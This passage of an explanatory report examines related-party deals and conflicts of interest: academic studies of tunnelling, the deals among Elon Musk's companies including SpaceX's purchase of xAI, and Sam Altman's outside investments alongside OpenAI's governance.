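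Forecasts also leave a lot of room for disagreement. Suppose everyone agrees that an AI company will be worth either $2 trillion or nothing in ten years, and that investors want a return of 15% a year. At that rate, a guaranteed $2 trillion in ten years would be worth about $494 billion today. Someone who gives the company a 50% chance of success would value it at $247 billion, and someone who gives it a 30% chance would value it at $148 billion. The difference is about as large as the overvaluation assumed in the merger example, and there is no reliable way to tell which forecast is better.

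Market prices help but don't settle the question. Before SpaceX's offering, Davis used four measures to compare what Tesla and SpaceX would each contribute to a merged company. The figures for SpaceX assume a market value of $1.75 trillion and include the $75 billion it planned to raise.

| Measure | Tesla's part | SpaceX's part |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| Revenue over the past year | 83.5% | 16.5% |
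| Profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization | 73.7% | 26.3% |
| Cash minus debt | 29.8% | 70.2% |

Davis expected a split of about 50–50 because investors were valuing both companies mainly on what they might do in the future. But Tesla's shareholders could have argued for a larger share by citing its revenue, and SpaceX's by citing its cash. A founder can benefit from this uncertainty without falsifying anything, by favoring an adviser or a measure that suits him. The resulting price may still be one that an honest appraiser could have reached.

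### Studies of business groups in other countries

People who tunnel money out of a company have good reason to hide it, so researchers usually have to look for indirect signs. In a 2002 study of Indian companies from 1989 to 1999, Bertrand and colleagues looked for profits that should have appeared in a company but did not. Many of the companies belonged to business groups, in which one family controls several companies but may own only a small part of some of them.

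When an industry has a good year, a typical company in it should earn more. If a family that controls a group of companies is tunneling, a company in which the family has a small stake should report less of this extra profit than expected. Other companies in the group should report more, even if nothing has changed in their own industries.

The study found both patterns. When results elsewhere in the industry predicted an extra rupee of profit, independent companies earned about 1.05 rupees more and group companies about 0.75 more. The shortfall was larger where directors owned fewer shares. The researchers used directors' shareholdings as a stand-in for the family's. About 61% of the shortfall seemed to reappear elsewhere in the group.

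Good years at one company raised profits at others in the group only when the first company's directors owned little of it. This is hard to explain as mutual insurance, which should work in both directions. The pattern was weaker with a different measure of the family's stake.

Ten years later, Siegel and Choudhury (2012), in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups*, argued that the study's results reflected ordinary differences between businesses. A company that makes complicated products has to spend more when demand rises, so its profits may grow less than those of a company that just resells goods, even if nobody takes money from it. Indian group companies more often made complicated products. After allowing for this, they found no evidence that groups typically took money from outside shareholders, though they thought a minority did.

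Siegel and Choudhury also found that the earlier database had left out companies that later failed, and that many companies had not reported exactly how much their insiders owned. They had more than 47,000 observations for the same years, compared with fewer than 19,000 in the original study.

The original study's logic is still useful, but its estimate of the missing money is too doubtful to apply to companies elsewhere. The objection about costs would be even more serious for AI companies, which may have to buy huge amounts of computing power when demand rises.

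Gandhi and Olenski cite research showing that companies in Korean business groups made acquisitions that benefited other companies in the group, and that the shares of Hong Kong companies did badly after related-party deals. The Korean research is the closest to the case of a founder who has one of his companies buy another.

Controlling shareholders also seem to do fewer related-party deals when self-dealing becomes riskier. In *The Cost of Related Party Transactions*, Singh, Chauhan and Jadiyappa (2026) found such a decline after India strengthened lenders' rights in 2016. Most of the decline was in deals the researchers classed as opportunistic.

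In *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2008) compared legal systems by asking lawyers in 102 countries about the same imaginary deal. A Mr. James owns 90% of a chain of hardware stores and 60% of a listed company, and he proposes that the listed company buy the chain's unused trucks. He would gain if the listed company overpaid. The researchers scored the laws of the 72 countries whose lawyers later confirmed the data. A country scored higher if its laws required more disclosure and independent approval, and if they made it easier for outside shareholders to sue.

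In countries with higher scores, buyers paid a smaller premium for controlling stakes, which suggests that control brought fewer private benefits. An increase of two standard deviations in the part of the score that covers disclosure and approval before a deal was associated with a premium about nine percentage points lower. The average premium was 11%.

But countries with strict rules on self-dealing often have other good institutions too, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not fully separate their effects. Switzerland was an exception, with weak protection for outside shareholders but a very valuable stock market.

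The study used laws from 2003 and does not measure how much a particular American founder takes. It does show that American law is most vulnerable in its reliance on lawsuits after a deal. Britain required independent experts to review the study's hypothetical deal and disinterested shareholders to approve it, while the United States required no shareholder vote. A limit on lawsuits, such as the 3% ownership threshold at SpaceX, therefore removes more protection in America than it would in a country that relies on approval beforehand.

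### Studies of American companies

Listed American companies have to disclose related-party deals, so researchers can compare companies that have them with companies that don't. *Narcissism, Related-Party Transactions, and the Limits of Disclosure* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) points out that these disclosures show investors that a deal happened, but not why or whose interests it served.

*Valuation of firms that disclose related party transactions* (Kohlbeck and Mayhew, 2010) examined companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American companies, in 2001. Investors valued companies with related-party deals significantly lower than those without, and the companies with such deals had slightly lower returns afterward. The deals may have reduced these companies' value, but weaker companies may also be more likely to do business with insiders.

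The effect of a related-party deal seems to depend on its type. Ryngaert and Thomas (2012), in *Not All Related Party Transactions (RPTs) Are the Same*, found no significant overall link between the volume of such deals and either profitability or market value relative to assets. But deals that began before the other party became an insider were harmless at worst. A supplier who later joins the board, for example, had to negotiate the original contract as an outsider. Deals between two companies that a founder already controls lack that protection.

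Kohlbeck, Lee and colleagues (2023) found in *Do related party transactions affect family firm valuations?* that family companies led by their founders were more likely than others to do related-party deals. Investors paid a premium for founder-led family companies, but a smaller one when the companies disclosed such deals. Honest founders may bear part of this cost. *Procedural and Substantive Review of Related Party Transactions* notes that investors who expect some controllers to take advantage of them will discount the shares of all controlled companies.

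Rule changes provide somewhat better evidence of cause and effect. In 2006 the SEC began requiring companies to disclose how they review related-party deals. *Economic Consequences of Corporate Governance Disclosure*, by Ole-Kristian Hope and Haihao Lu on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compares companies that had to start disclosing this with those that already did so voluntarily. The first group reduced related-party deals more, and the return investors demanded from it fell. The changes were larger at companies whose boards had been weaker.

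The comparison is imperfect because companies that volunteer information may differ in other ways. Hope, Lu and Peng (2025) found a similar decline in deals after a 2014 standard required auditors to examine them more closely. The decline was greater at smaller companies and at those dealing with chief executives, board chairs or main shareholders.

A controlling shareholder does not necessarily reduce a company's value. Research described in *Controller-Induced Depression*, from the economic consulting firm Analysis Group, compared controlled companies in the S&P 1500 in 2010 and 2020 with similar companies that had no controller, and found no significant differences in performance. This result is about control in general, and one very large deal could still badly hurt outside shareholders at a company that had otherwise done well. None of these American samples from 2001 to 2020 includes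 a deal between one founder's companies nearly as large as SpaceX's purchase of xAI.

The most detailed American measurement comes from a study of Illinois nursing homes. Gandhi and Olenski tracked how much a home's costs rose when it began paying a related company for property or management. They estimated that 68% of the industry's profits in 2019 were hidden in such inflated payments.

The estimate assumes that costs did not jump at the same time for another reason, such as a sudden improvement in the service. The researchers found little change in how the homes operated, which supports that assumption. The owners probably broke no law, and their main motives differed from those of a founder taking value from outside shareholders. Low reported profits help nursing homes argue for higher government payments, and moving a building to another company protects it from malpractice claims.

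That makes 68% a poor guide to technology companies, but it shows that American owners can move most of an industry's profits through ordinary rents and fees. Gandhi and Olenski could measure this only because Illinois collects unusually detailed reports. Many American financial databases do not record related-party deals.

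## Deals among Elon Musk's companies, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, Musk's companies swapped chips, sold one another batteries and trucks, invested in one another and merged twice. He held most of the votes at SpaceX, X and xAI throughout, so other shareholders could not outvote him on deals among those three. He had no majority at Tesla, but being its chief executive seems to have been enough for him to direct the earliest of these deals.

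### Nvidia chips ordered by Tesla

In June 2024 CNBC reported on internal emails at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. According to the emails, Musk had Nvidia send X 12,000 H100 chips that Tesla had been due to receive. In return, Tesla would get 12,000 chips that X had ordered for January and June 2024. CNBC valued Tesla's delayed chips at more than $500 million.

Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. Tesla was still building the space for them in Texas. If he was right, the swap made sense, since X could use the chips at once and Tesla lost nothing by waiting. If Tesla could have found room for them, the delay cost it money. Renting 12,000 chips around the clock at $2.50 per chip per hour costs about $22 million a month.

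Musk had a financial reason to favor X, because he owned a much larger share of it than of Tesla. Neither company has disclosed any payment to Tesla for Tesla's place in the queue, or any review by Tesla's other directors. An exchange like this is very hard to see in the companies' accounts, because each company pays Nvidia for the chips it receives. Outside shareholders learned of it only because CNBC obtained the emails.

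### xAI's purchase of X

Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022 and renamed it X. On March 28, 2025, xAI bought X with new xAI shares. Musk announced that the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, after subtracting $12 billion of debt. On those figures, X's shareholders received about 29% of the merged company. More than a year later, SpaceX disclosed that X's shareholders had received 2.776 xAI shares for each X share.

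Musk was a director, officer, and controlling shareholder of both companies. An xAI investor told Reuters at the time that Musk had not asked investors to approve the deal. Musk did not publish the calculations behind either valuation.

The price for X looks high. It was $45 billion before subtracting debt, slightly more than Musk had paid for Twitter. But Twitter had revenue of about $5.1 billion in 2021, and SpaceX's restated accounts show only $2.6 billion for X and xAI together in 2024. The accounts also include a $3.8 billion write-down in 2023, nearly all of which must have come from X because xAI was less than a year old. In August 2024, Fidelity, an investment manager that owned part of X, valued its stake at almost 80% less than it had paid.

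X owned 250 million xAI shares, worth $5.4 billion at the price of xAI's last funding round of 2024 and more at the merger valuation. A higher price for xAI therefore also raised the value of X. Only the relative valuation matters in a stock merger, and because neither company had a market price, outsiders cannot tell which side got the better terms.

Musk argued that the merger would combine X's data and users with xAI's models and computing power. But xAI could have licensed the data, and it was already offering Grok on X. A licence would not have exposed xAI's shareholders to X's debt. X could have ended a licence or raised its price, though there was little risk of that while Musk controlled both companies.

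### Investments by SpaceX and Tesla

SpaceX invested in xAI before buying it. In 2025 xAI sold a series of preferred shares at $36.56 each. If the company fails, owners of preferred shares recover their money before ordinary shareholders do. SpaceX's accounts imply that it held about 55 million of these shares, which would have cost $2 billion. Other investors paid the same price for about 120 million shares in the series.

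This investment is hard to find in SpaceX's accounts, which present SpaceX, X and xAI as one company for every year shown and so leave out transactions among the three. The shares from the investment appear in a footnote about why xAI had issued more shares than outsiders held. The accounts also include a purchase of 11.8 million xAI shares for $600 million, or about $51 each, from an unnamed existing shareholder.

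In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders voted on a nonbinding shareholder proposal for the company to invest in xAI. Tesla's board made no recommendation. About 54% of the votes were in favor when abstentions were excluded, but only 43% when they were included, and the proposal failed.

Support among shareholders other than Musk may have been even lower. He owned roughly 413 million shares, not counting those from his pay awards. If he voted them for the proposal, other shareholders cast only about 650 million of the 1.06 billion votes in favor, compared with 916 million against. The vote is therefore weak evidence that outside shareholders wanted the deal.

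Tesla agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI anyway on January 16, 2026, and announced the deal later that month. It would buy preferred shares in xAI's latest series at $75.46 each. Tesla said its terms were the same as those of other investors in the round. According to SpaceX, investors had already paid $13.5 billion for shares in that series by the end of 2025. xAI had named Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority, Nvidia and Cisco among the investors in the round.

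That is better evidence of a fair price than anything Musk published about the X deal, and it roughly meets the condition in his 2024 poll that outside investors set the valuation. But not all of these investors were equally independent. Valor, which also took part, is the investment firm of SpaceX director Antonio Gracias. Nvidia sells chips to xAI, so it profits from xAI's spending and can afford to pay more for xAI shares than Tesla can.

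The business case for the investment was that xAI's models could improve Tesla's cars and robots, and the two companies signed an agreement to look for joint projects. Critics could reply that Tesla was already able to buy xAI's products without owning a stake in the company. Tesla's announcement did not name the directors who had approved the investment or mention that xAI might soon merge with SpaceX, which it did within days.

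### SpaceX's purchase of xAI

SpaceX and xAI signed their merger agreement on January 31, 2026, and completed the deal on February 2. SpaceX made the terms public in May, when it attached the *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public filing for its stock offering.

xAI had only one director, who approved the merger and declared it fair to xAI's shareholders. That was presumably Musk, since SpaceX lists him as a director of xAI before the deal. SpaceX's directors approved it unanimously. The agreement's opening statements, which list these approvals, do not mention a special committee on either side. Any xAI shareholder who had not consented could demand the fair value of their shares in cash under Nevada law, where xAI was incorporated. That gave xAI's outside shareholders a way to challenge the price, but it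 did nothing for SpaceX's.

Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. The merger agreement does not explain this ratio, which equals $75.46 divided by $526.59. The first figure is the cash xAI employees could choose for each share instead, the same price as in xAI's latest funding round. The second is the value the agreement gave a SpaceX share for calculating employees' taxes.

Outside investors had recently paid the merger's price for xAI shares, but they had bought preferred shares, and the merger valued ordinary shares at the same price. That probably made xAI look more valuable than it was. SpaceX's share price had also risen from the $421 it used in a December 2025 sale of employees' shares. At that earlier price, xAI's shareholders would have received about 24% of the merged company instead of 20%, so the increase favored SpaceX's existing shareholders.

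The two businesses' 2025 results allow a rough check. SpaceX has not published separate accounts for xAI, but it reports results for its AI segment, which consists of xAI and X.

| 2025 | Rockets and satellites | xAI and X |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merger value | 80% | 20% |
| Revenue | $15.5 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Revenue growth | 36% | 22% |
| Operating profit or loss | $3.8 billion profit | $6.4 billion loss |
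| Capital spending | $8.0 billion | $12.7 billion |

xAI and X brought in 17% of the revenue, so 20% of the merged company might seem about right. But they were growing more slowly than the rest of SpaceX and losing a great deal of money. To justify the price, investors had to believe that xAI's heavy spending would soon pay off.

Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, passing revenue from Starlink, its satellite internet service. Much of the growth came from renting out computing power on the ground, rather than from the orbital data centers Musk had used to justify the merger. Customers include xAI's competitor Anthropic, which signed a contract in May.

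This is good news for SpaceX's shareholders, but it does not settle whether the price was fair in February. The revenue includes sales from Cursor, a coding software company that SpaceX acquired later. SpaceX also disclosed that either side can end the Anthropic contract with 90 days' notice.

Musk stood to gain from a high valuation of xAI because, by Forbes's estimates, he owned more of it (about 49%) than of SpaceX (about 42%) before the merger. On those figures, he would have gained only about 7 cents for every dollar that moved from SpaceX's shareholders to xAI's. If xAI was really worth $150 billion, as in the earlier example, the transfer was $80 billion and his gain about $5.6 billion.

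Musk's pay gave him another reason to want a high valuation for xAI. In November 2025, xAI granted him an award that paid out as its valuation rose. He earned the first part before the merger and received 25.2 million SpaceX shares for it (adjusted for a later five-for-one split), worth about $2.7 billion at the merger price. In March, SpaceX cancelled those shares and the rest of the award and gave him the 302 million unvested shares that depend partly on data centers beyond Earth.

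The merger also protected Musk's control. Before the split, SpaceX issued 321.7 million shares with one vote each and 121.7 million with ten votes each. The ten-vote shares replaced xAI's high-vote shares and carried 79% of the new votes. If Musk owned most of them, as seems likely, SpaceX could issue shares worth more than $230 billion without reducing his share of the vote by much.

### The debts that came with xAI

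Buying xAI put SpaceX in technical default on a $1.5 billion credit line, because xAI and X had more debt than the terms allowed. The banks waived the default a month later. SpaceX then took out a $20 billion loan and spent $18.9 billion repaying xAI's and X's lenders, including $1.16 billion in penalties for paying early.

Refinancing made sense because it lowered the interest rate. X's largest loan charged 6.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate, while SpaceX's new loan charged at most 1.75 points above it, which saves more than $300 million a year on $6.5 billion. But the new rate was lower because lenders trusted SpaceX to repay, and SpaceX's shareholders now bear the risk of debts that only X and xAI had owed. The old lenders also benefited, since they were repaid in full, with a premium, years before most of the loans were due.

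The deal was therefore partly a rescue for X's creditors, and Bloomberg's description of it as a lifeline for xAI suggests the same. But xAI was not necessarily about to fail. Investors had just put billions of dollars into it, and it might have raised more on its own.

SpaceX's accounts will make it hard to judge the purchase of xAI later. Because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX recorded xAI's assets at the values already in xAI's books, and the $250 billion price does not appear on its balance sheet. In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer records the business at the price it paid and must write that down if the business turns out to be worth much less. SpaceX would never have to write down the $250 billion.

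### What became of Tesla's stake

Tesla's investment in xAI needed regulatory approval, so Tesla had not yet paid for its shares when SpaceX bought xAI. The merger turned Tesla's right to buy xAI shares into a right to buy SpaceX shares at the same exchange ratio. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in March that the government had cleared the conversion.

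The government filings listed Musk as the seller of the stake because American antitrust filings name the person who ultimately controls a company. SpaceX issued the shares itself, so the listing does not mean that Tesla's $2 billion went to him.

For $2 billion, Tesla would have received about 26.5 million xAI shares. Each xAI share converted into 0.1433 SpaceX shares, for a total of 3.8 million, or 19 million after the split. Based on the October share counts in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), that is about 0.14% of the company, far too little to give Tesla any influence over it.

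Tesla's shareholders had debated buying part of an AI company, but Tesla ended up owning part of a much larger business that mainly launched rockets and satellites. Tesla also lost its preferred shares' first claim on xAI's assets. In exchange, it got stock in a stronger company that was about to go public, which would make the shares easier to sell. Tesla received the same exchange ratio as xAI's other shareholders.

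Tesla agreed to invest only 15 days before the merger agreement. Tesla has not said whether its directors knew then that a merger was likely. If they did, they were in effect deciding whether to buy SpaceX shares at $526.59. Otherwise, Musk may have known something important about the investment that they did not.

### Batteries and trucks from Tesla

Tesla is also one of xAI's suppliers. According to SpaceX, xAI bought $191 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2024, $506 million in 2025 and $303 million in the first four months of 2026. Nearly all of this was for Megapack batteries. xAI had an obvious use for them, because AI data centers need large amounts of steady power and batteries can smooth out sudden swings in demand.

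Tesla reported $430 million in 2025 Megapack sales to xAI, less than SpaceX's figure of $506 million. An outsider cannot reconcile the two figures. The companies may have recorded some deliveries at different times, and SpaceX describes the $506 million as "goods and services" in one place and as Megapacks in another.

xAI appears to have paid no less than Tesla's other customers, and perhaps slightly more. The batteries cost Tesla $285 million, so its gross margin on the sale was about 34%, compared with about 30% across its energy business. Musk owned a larger share of xAI than of Tesla, so a high price would have cost him money overall. However, larger projects can have different margins, and xAI may have paid extra for fast delivery.

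SpaceX also bought $131 million of Tesla's Cybertruck pickups in 2025 at the manufacturer's suggested retail price. That price was available to anyone, but a customer spending $131 million would normally ask for a discount. SpaceX also did not explain in its filing why it needed so many trucks, and the purchase helped Tesla's sales.

Other dealings with Musk's businesses were much smaller. In 2025 SpaceX paid $4 million to a security company he owns, and xAI paid $2 million in rent to another of his companies. Tesla spent $4 million on advertising on X.

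### Computing equipment from Valor

The largest ongoing contracts are with Valor, a director's firm, rather than with one of Musk's own companies. An xAI subsidiary has signed three leases with Valor for computing equipment. The figures below are from SpaceX's June 2026 amendment.

| Lease | Signed | Total payments | Debt recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | October 2025 | $6,986 million | $4,507 million at the end of 2025 |
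| Second | January 2026 | $6,633 million | $5,365 million |
| Third | April 2026 | $6,587 million | None by the end of March 2026 |

The payments total about $20.2 billion, of which xAI had paid $2.8 billion by the end of April 2026. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees them. For the first lease, SpaceX names X.AI Corp., part of xAI, as the guarantor of some obligations. A guarantee from a subsidiary puts less of SpaceX's other property at risk than one from the parent company.

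The first two leases were sale-leasebacks, in which a company sells equipment and rents it back from the buyer. The seller gets cash immediately and pays rent over several years. If the buyer gains control of the equipment, the seller removes it from its books and records the rent as a cost. But if the lease leaves the seller with most of the equipment's benefits and risks, accountants treat the sale as a loan secured by the equipment.

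Accountants call this a "failed sale-leaseback", though nothing has gone wrong with the contract. SpaceX kept the equipment on its balance sheet and recorded the cash as debt owed to a related party. That debt was $9.0 billion at the end of March 2026. This treatment helps outside shareholders see that the leases are really a way for xAI to borrow through a director's firm.

SpaceX does not state an interest rate for the leases, but it recorded $186 million of interest on them in the first quarter of 2026, while the debt rose from $4.5 billion to $9.0 billion. That implies an annual rate between 8% and 11%, depending on when in the quarter the second lease began. Most of xAI's and X's other loans cost between 9.5% and 12.5%, so the first two leases do not look overpriced.

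Outside lenders had also looked at the terms. In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced that its funds had led $3.5 billion of financing for Valor's purchase of $5.4 billion of equipment to lease to xAI. Much of the rent therefore goes to Valor's lenders and investors, and Valor's own profit may be a small part of the $20.2 billion. SpaceX has not disclosed how much Valor earns.

The third lease is harder to defend. By April 2026 xAI belonged to SpaceX, which had just borrowed $20 billion, probably at less than 6%. If the new lease cost as much as the earlier ones, SpaceX was paying at least two percentage points more than it paid the banks. On $5 billion, each extra point costs $50 million a year. SpaceX could answer that the bank loan lasted two years at most, that it had already used most of the money to repay xAI's old debts, and that a five-year lease was safer. That is reasonable,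 but outside shareholders cannot know whether SpaceX asked anyone else for a better offer.

Gracias also had interests on several sides. Valor had invested in xAI, and funds linked to Valor owned SpaceX shares. As shareholders, those funds would bear a small part of any overpayment, while Valor and its investors could receive all of it. SpaceX does not say who approved the leases. It planned for its audit committee to start reviewing related-party deals under a written policy at the time of the stock offering, after all three leases were in place.

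### What the auditor said

PricewaterhouseCoopers, SpaceX's auditor since 2012, added a paragraph to its report under the heading "Significant Transactions with Related Parties". It referred readers to the note describing those transactions, which covers the Valor lease and the purchases from Tesla. Auditors use such paragraphs to draw attention to something important in the accounts. The paragraph did not criticize the deals, and the auditor concluded that the accounts were fairly presented in all material respects.

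An auditor checks whether a company has recorded and described its deals properly, not whether they were good for shareholders. SpaceX's auditor did not list the related-party deals among the matters that had required its most difficult judgments. It listed only how the company estimates revenue from long-term space and satellite contracts.

The audit covered only the years through 2025. By then xAI had signed just one of the three Valor leases, and SpaceX had not yet bought xAI. The accounts for the first quarter of 2026, which include the merger and the second lease, were unaudited.

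## Sam Altman's outside investments and OpenAI's dealings

A chief executive can have a serious conflict of interest without controlling a company's votes. Sam Altman runs OpenAI but holds no direct equity in it. He says he has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" to the company, through an old investment in the startup accelerator Y Combinator (Dina, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, 2026). But at the end of 2025 he held more than $2 billion of shares in companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

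Sam Altman's other holdings matter more because he owns almost none of OpenAI. If OpenAI overpays a company he has invested in, he bears almost none of the cost. He owns about a third of Helion, which is trying to generate power by nuclear fusion, so he would gain about 33 cents of every dollar that OpenAI overpaid it. Altman now calls his decision to take no equity in OpenAI a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing". But even if he owned 5% of OpenAI, he would still gain about 28 cents on each overpaid dollar.

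### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. When it reorganized in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then owned 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft owned about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees owned 47%.

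The Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, regardless of the ownership stakes above. It holds this power through a special class of shares, under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set the state's conditions for the reorganization. The Foundation can also remove directors. Other shareholders can remove them by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the change. If votes matched ownership, about 90% of the other shares would have to support a removal that the Foundation opposed, and the Foundation would then choose the replacement.

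Altman cannot pick his own board as Musk can at SpaceX. He has one seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board and one on the company's, and the other directors can dismiss him. But the two boards have nearly the same members, which weakens this check. After three appointments in 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. The exceptions were Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose appointment the Foundation announced in September. California's agreement had called for a second "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. Christiano was new, but his appointment seems to serve the same purpose.

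In a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen said the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. That overstates the case, since Kolter later testified that his committee had formally asked for delays to two models, and the nonprofit's directors had once fired Altman. But neither example shows how well the board handles Altman's investments.

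The agreement also requires a majority of independent directors, a conflict-of-interest policy and an audit committee of only independent directors. The company's own board decides who counts as independent. In a later review, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI had not published the details of its conflict policy or who sits on its committees. It also objected that two directors who joined in July, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, run companies that are large OpenAI customers. Such directors may want good terms from OpenAI for their own companies, but they have no obvious reason to favor Altman's companies.

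### Contracts, investments and talks

In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 400 companies that Altman had invested in. A shared investor creates little conflict until the companies deal or compete with each other. The table separates completed deals from looser contacts.

| Company | Altman's interest | Dealing with OpenAI | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | About a third, worth $1.7 billion | Agreements on future power, 2024 and March 2026 | Signed, but no power bought |
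| Reddit (online forums) | Over $600 million in March 2024; sold by the end of 2025 | Content partnership, May 2024 | Signed |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | Computing worth over $10 billion, 2026 | Signed |
| Software Applications (Mac software) | Passive stake through a fund | Purchase of the company, October 2025 | Completed |
| Merge Labs (brain interfaces) | Co-founder | Investment by OpenAI, January 2026 | Completed |
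| Rain AI (AI chips) | Over $1 million | Letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips, 2019 | Non-binding |
| Oklo (nuclear reactors) | Investor, and chairman until April 2025 | Possible future partnership | No known contract |
| Stoke Space (rockets) | Investor through his family office | Approach about data centers in space, 2025 | Talks |

The list of nine companies shown in court also included the payments company Stripe, in which Altman held $633 million of shares, and Retro Biosciences, an anti-aging company in which he held $258 million. The list did not include Rain AI or Oklo.

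Altman invested in Helion in 2015, became its chairman that year and invested another $375 million in 2021, according to GeekWire. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for the idea. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" when the companies signed their 2024 agreement. When a lawyer asked what that meant, he said his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Helion also said he had recused himself, and that he left its board in March 2026 so the companies could explore future partnerships.

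Such a recusal leaves much of a chief executive's influence intact. By recommending a supplier to the board, he influences the choice before anyone votes, and the people who then negotiate the contract usually work for him. Altman also acknowledged that he had spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power while he chaired Helion. His knowledge may still have helped OpenAI, which needs enormous amounts of electricity and could gain a lot from an early claim on a new source.

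OpenAI has never received power from Helion, and no company has yet shown that fusion can be commercially viable. Helion can still benefit from its agreements with OpenAI. According to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion has used that deal to attract investors. Fifty gigawatts is roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. OpenAI may lose nothing by holding a right it never uses, while Altman's Helion shares become more valuable because a famous customer has signed up. The earlier formula for overpayment does not count this kind of gain.

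Altman also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, according to Journal reporting quoted in a House Oversight Committee (2026) letter to him. Private investors had valued Helion at $5.4 billion. At the higher valuation, OpenAI would have received about 1.4% of the company. If Helion was worth $5.4 billion before the investment, that holding would have been worth about $84 million, so OpenAI would have overpaid by more than $400 million. Altman would have gained about $140 million of that through his Helion stake, but on paper the stake would have risen from $1.7 billion to more than $10 billion.

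Helion may have made enough progress to deserve a higher valuation, though a sixfold increase would have needed strong evidence. Some OpenAI employees reportedly avoided an internal chat channel about the proposal because they worried that their messages would end up in court. OpenAI refused to invest, so Altman's position evidently did not guarantee him the deal he wanted.

**Reddit.** In May 2024, two months after Reddit went public, OpenAI agreed to a content partnership with the company that GeekWire valued at $200 million. OpenAI disclosed at the time that Altman was a Reddit shareholder, and said its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. At the trial, Altman said he had also taken part in the negotiations. He said the companies had reached the deal through a mediator while facing a possible lawsuit, and that OpenAI's directors wanted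 him involved because nobody knew more about the matter. He also said that other people were in the room, that the board approved the final terms, and that this was "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

Altman's arrangement was closer to disclosure followed by board approval than to what most people mean by recusal, which is staying out of the negotiations. Disclosure and approval can also protect a company if the directors know enough to reject a bad price. Altman owned a little under a tenth of Reddit, so if OpenAI had overpaid Reddit by $10 million, the overpayment would have been worth less than $1 million to him, before any effect on the share price.

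The Cerebras contract is the largest in the table by value, but it gives Altman very little reason to favor Cerebras. His $3.2 million stake was about 0.04% of the company at its September 2025 valuation of $8.1 billion, so he would gain about $400,000 if OpenAI overpaid by $1 billion.

When OpenAI bought Software Applications, it disclosed Altman's interest. It said two other executives had led the purchase and independent board committees had approved it. Outside investors joined OpenAI in funding Merge Labs, which is some evidence that the price was reasonable. The Rain AI letter, which Wired reported in 2023, did not oblige OpenAI to buy anything.

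How well recusal works also depends on who takes over. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, holds stakes in Cerebras and Helion, according to The American Bazaar, and owns a percentage of Altman's family fund. In an email read in court, the head of Musk's family office suggested that this would give Brockman "a greater allegiance to Sam". When asked whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

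Unlike Altman, he has a lot to lose if OpenAI makes a bad deal. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026) puts his holding in OpenAI at almost $30 billion, or about 3.5% of a company reportedly worth $850 billion. Unless he owns a larger percentage of Helion, directly and indirectly, than of OpenAI, he would lose money overall if OpenAI overpaid Helion.

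### The board's removal of Altman in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Altman as chief executive. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave the public few details at the time. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), another summary of the Journal's reporting, directors were uneasy about how little they knew of his startup investments, and some thought the lack of disclosure made it impossible to tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals.

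Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Fortune (2024) reported that regulatory filings showed him owning more than 75% of the fund, which had raised $175 million, but that he had not invested his own money and OpenAI said he would not benefit financially. OpenAI transferred control of the fund to one of its partners in March 2024. If OpenAI's account is right, Altman did not profit from the arrangement, but directors still needed to know who legally owned a fund that carried the company's name.

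The board had clear legal authority to remove Altman, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor could vote to reverse its decision. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and the rest of the staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned, and other investors also pressed for his return. Altman returned in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board, as did Brockman, who had supported him.

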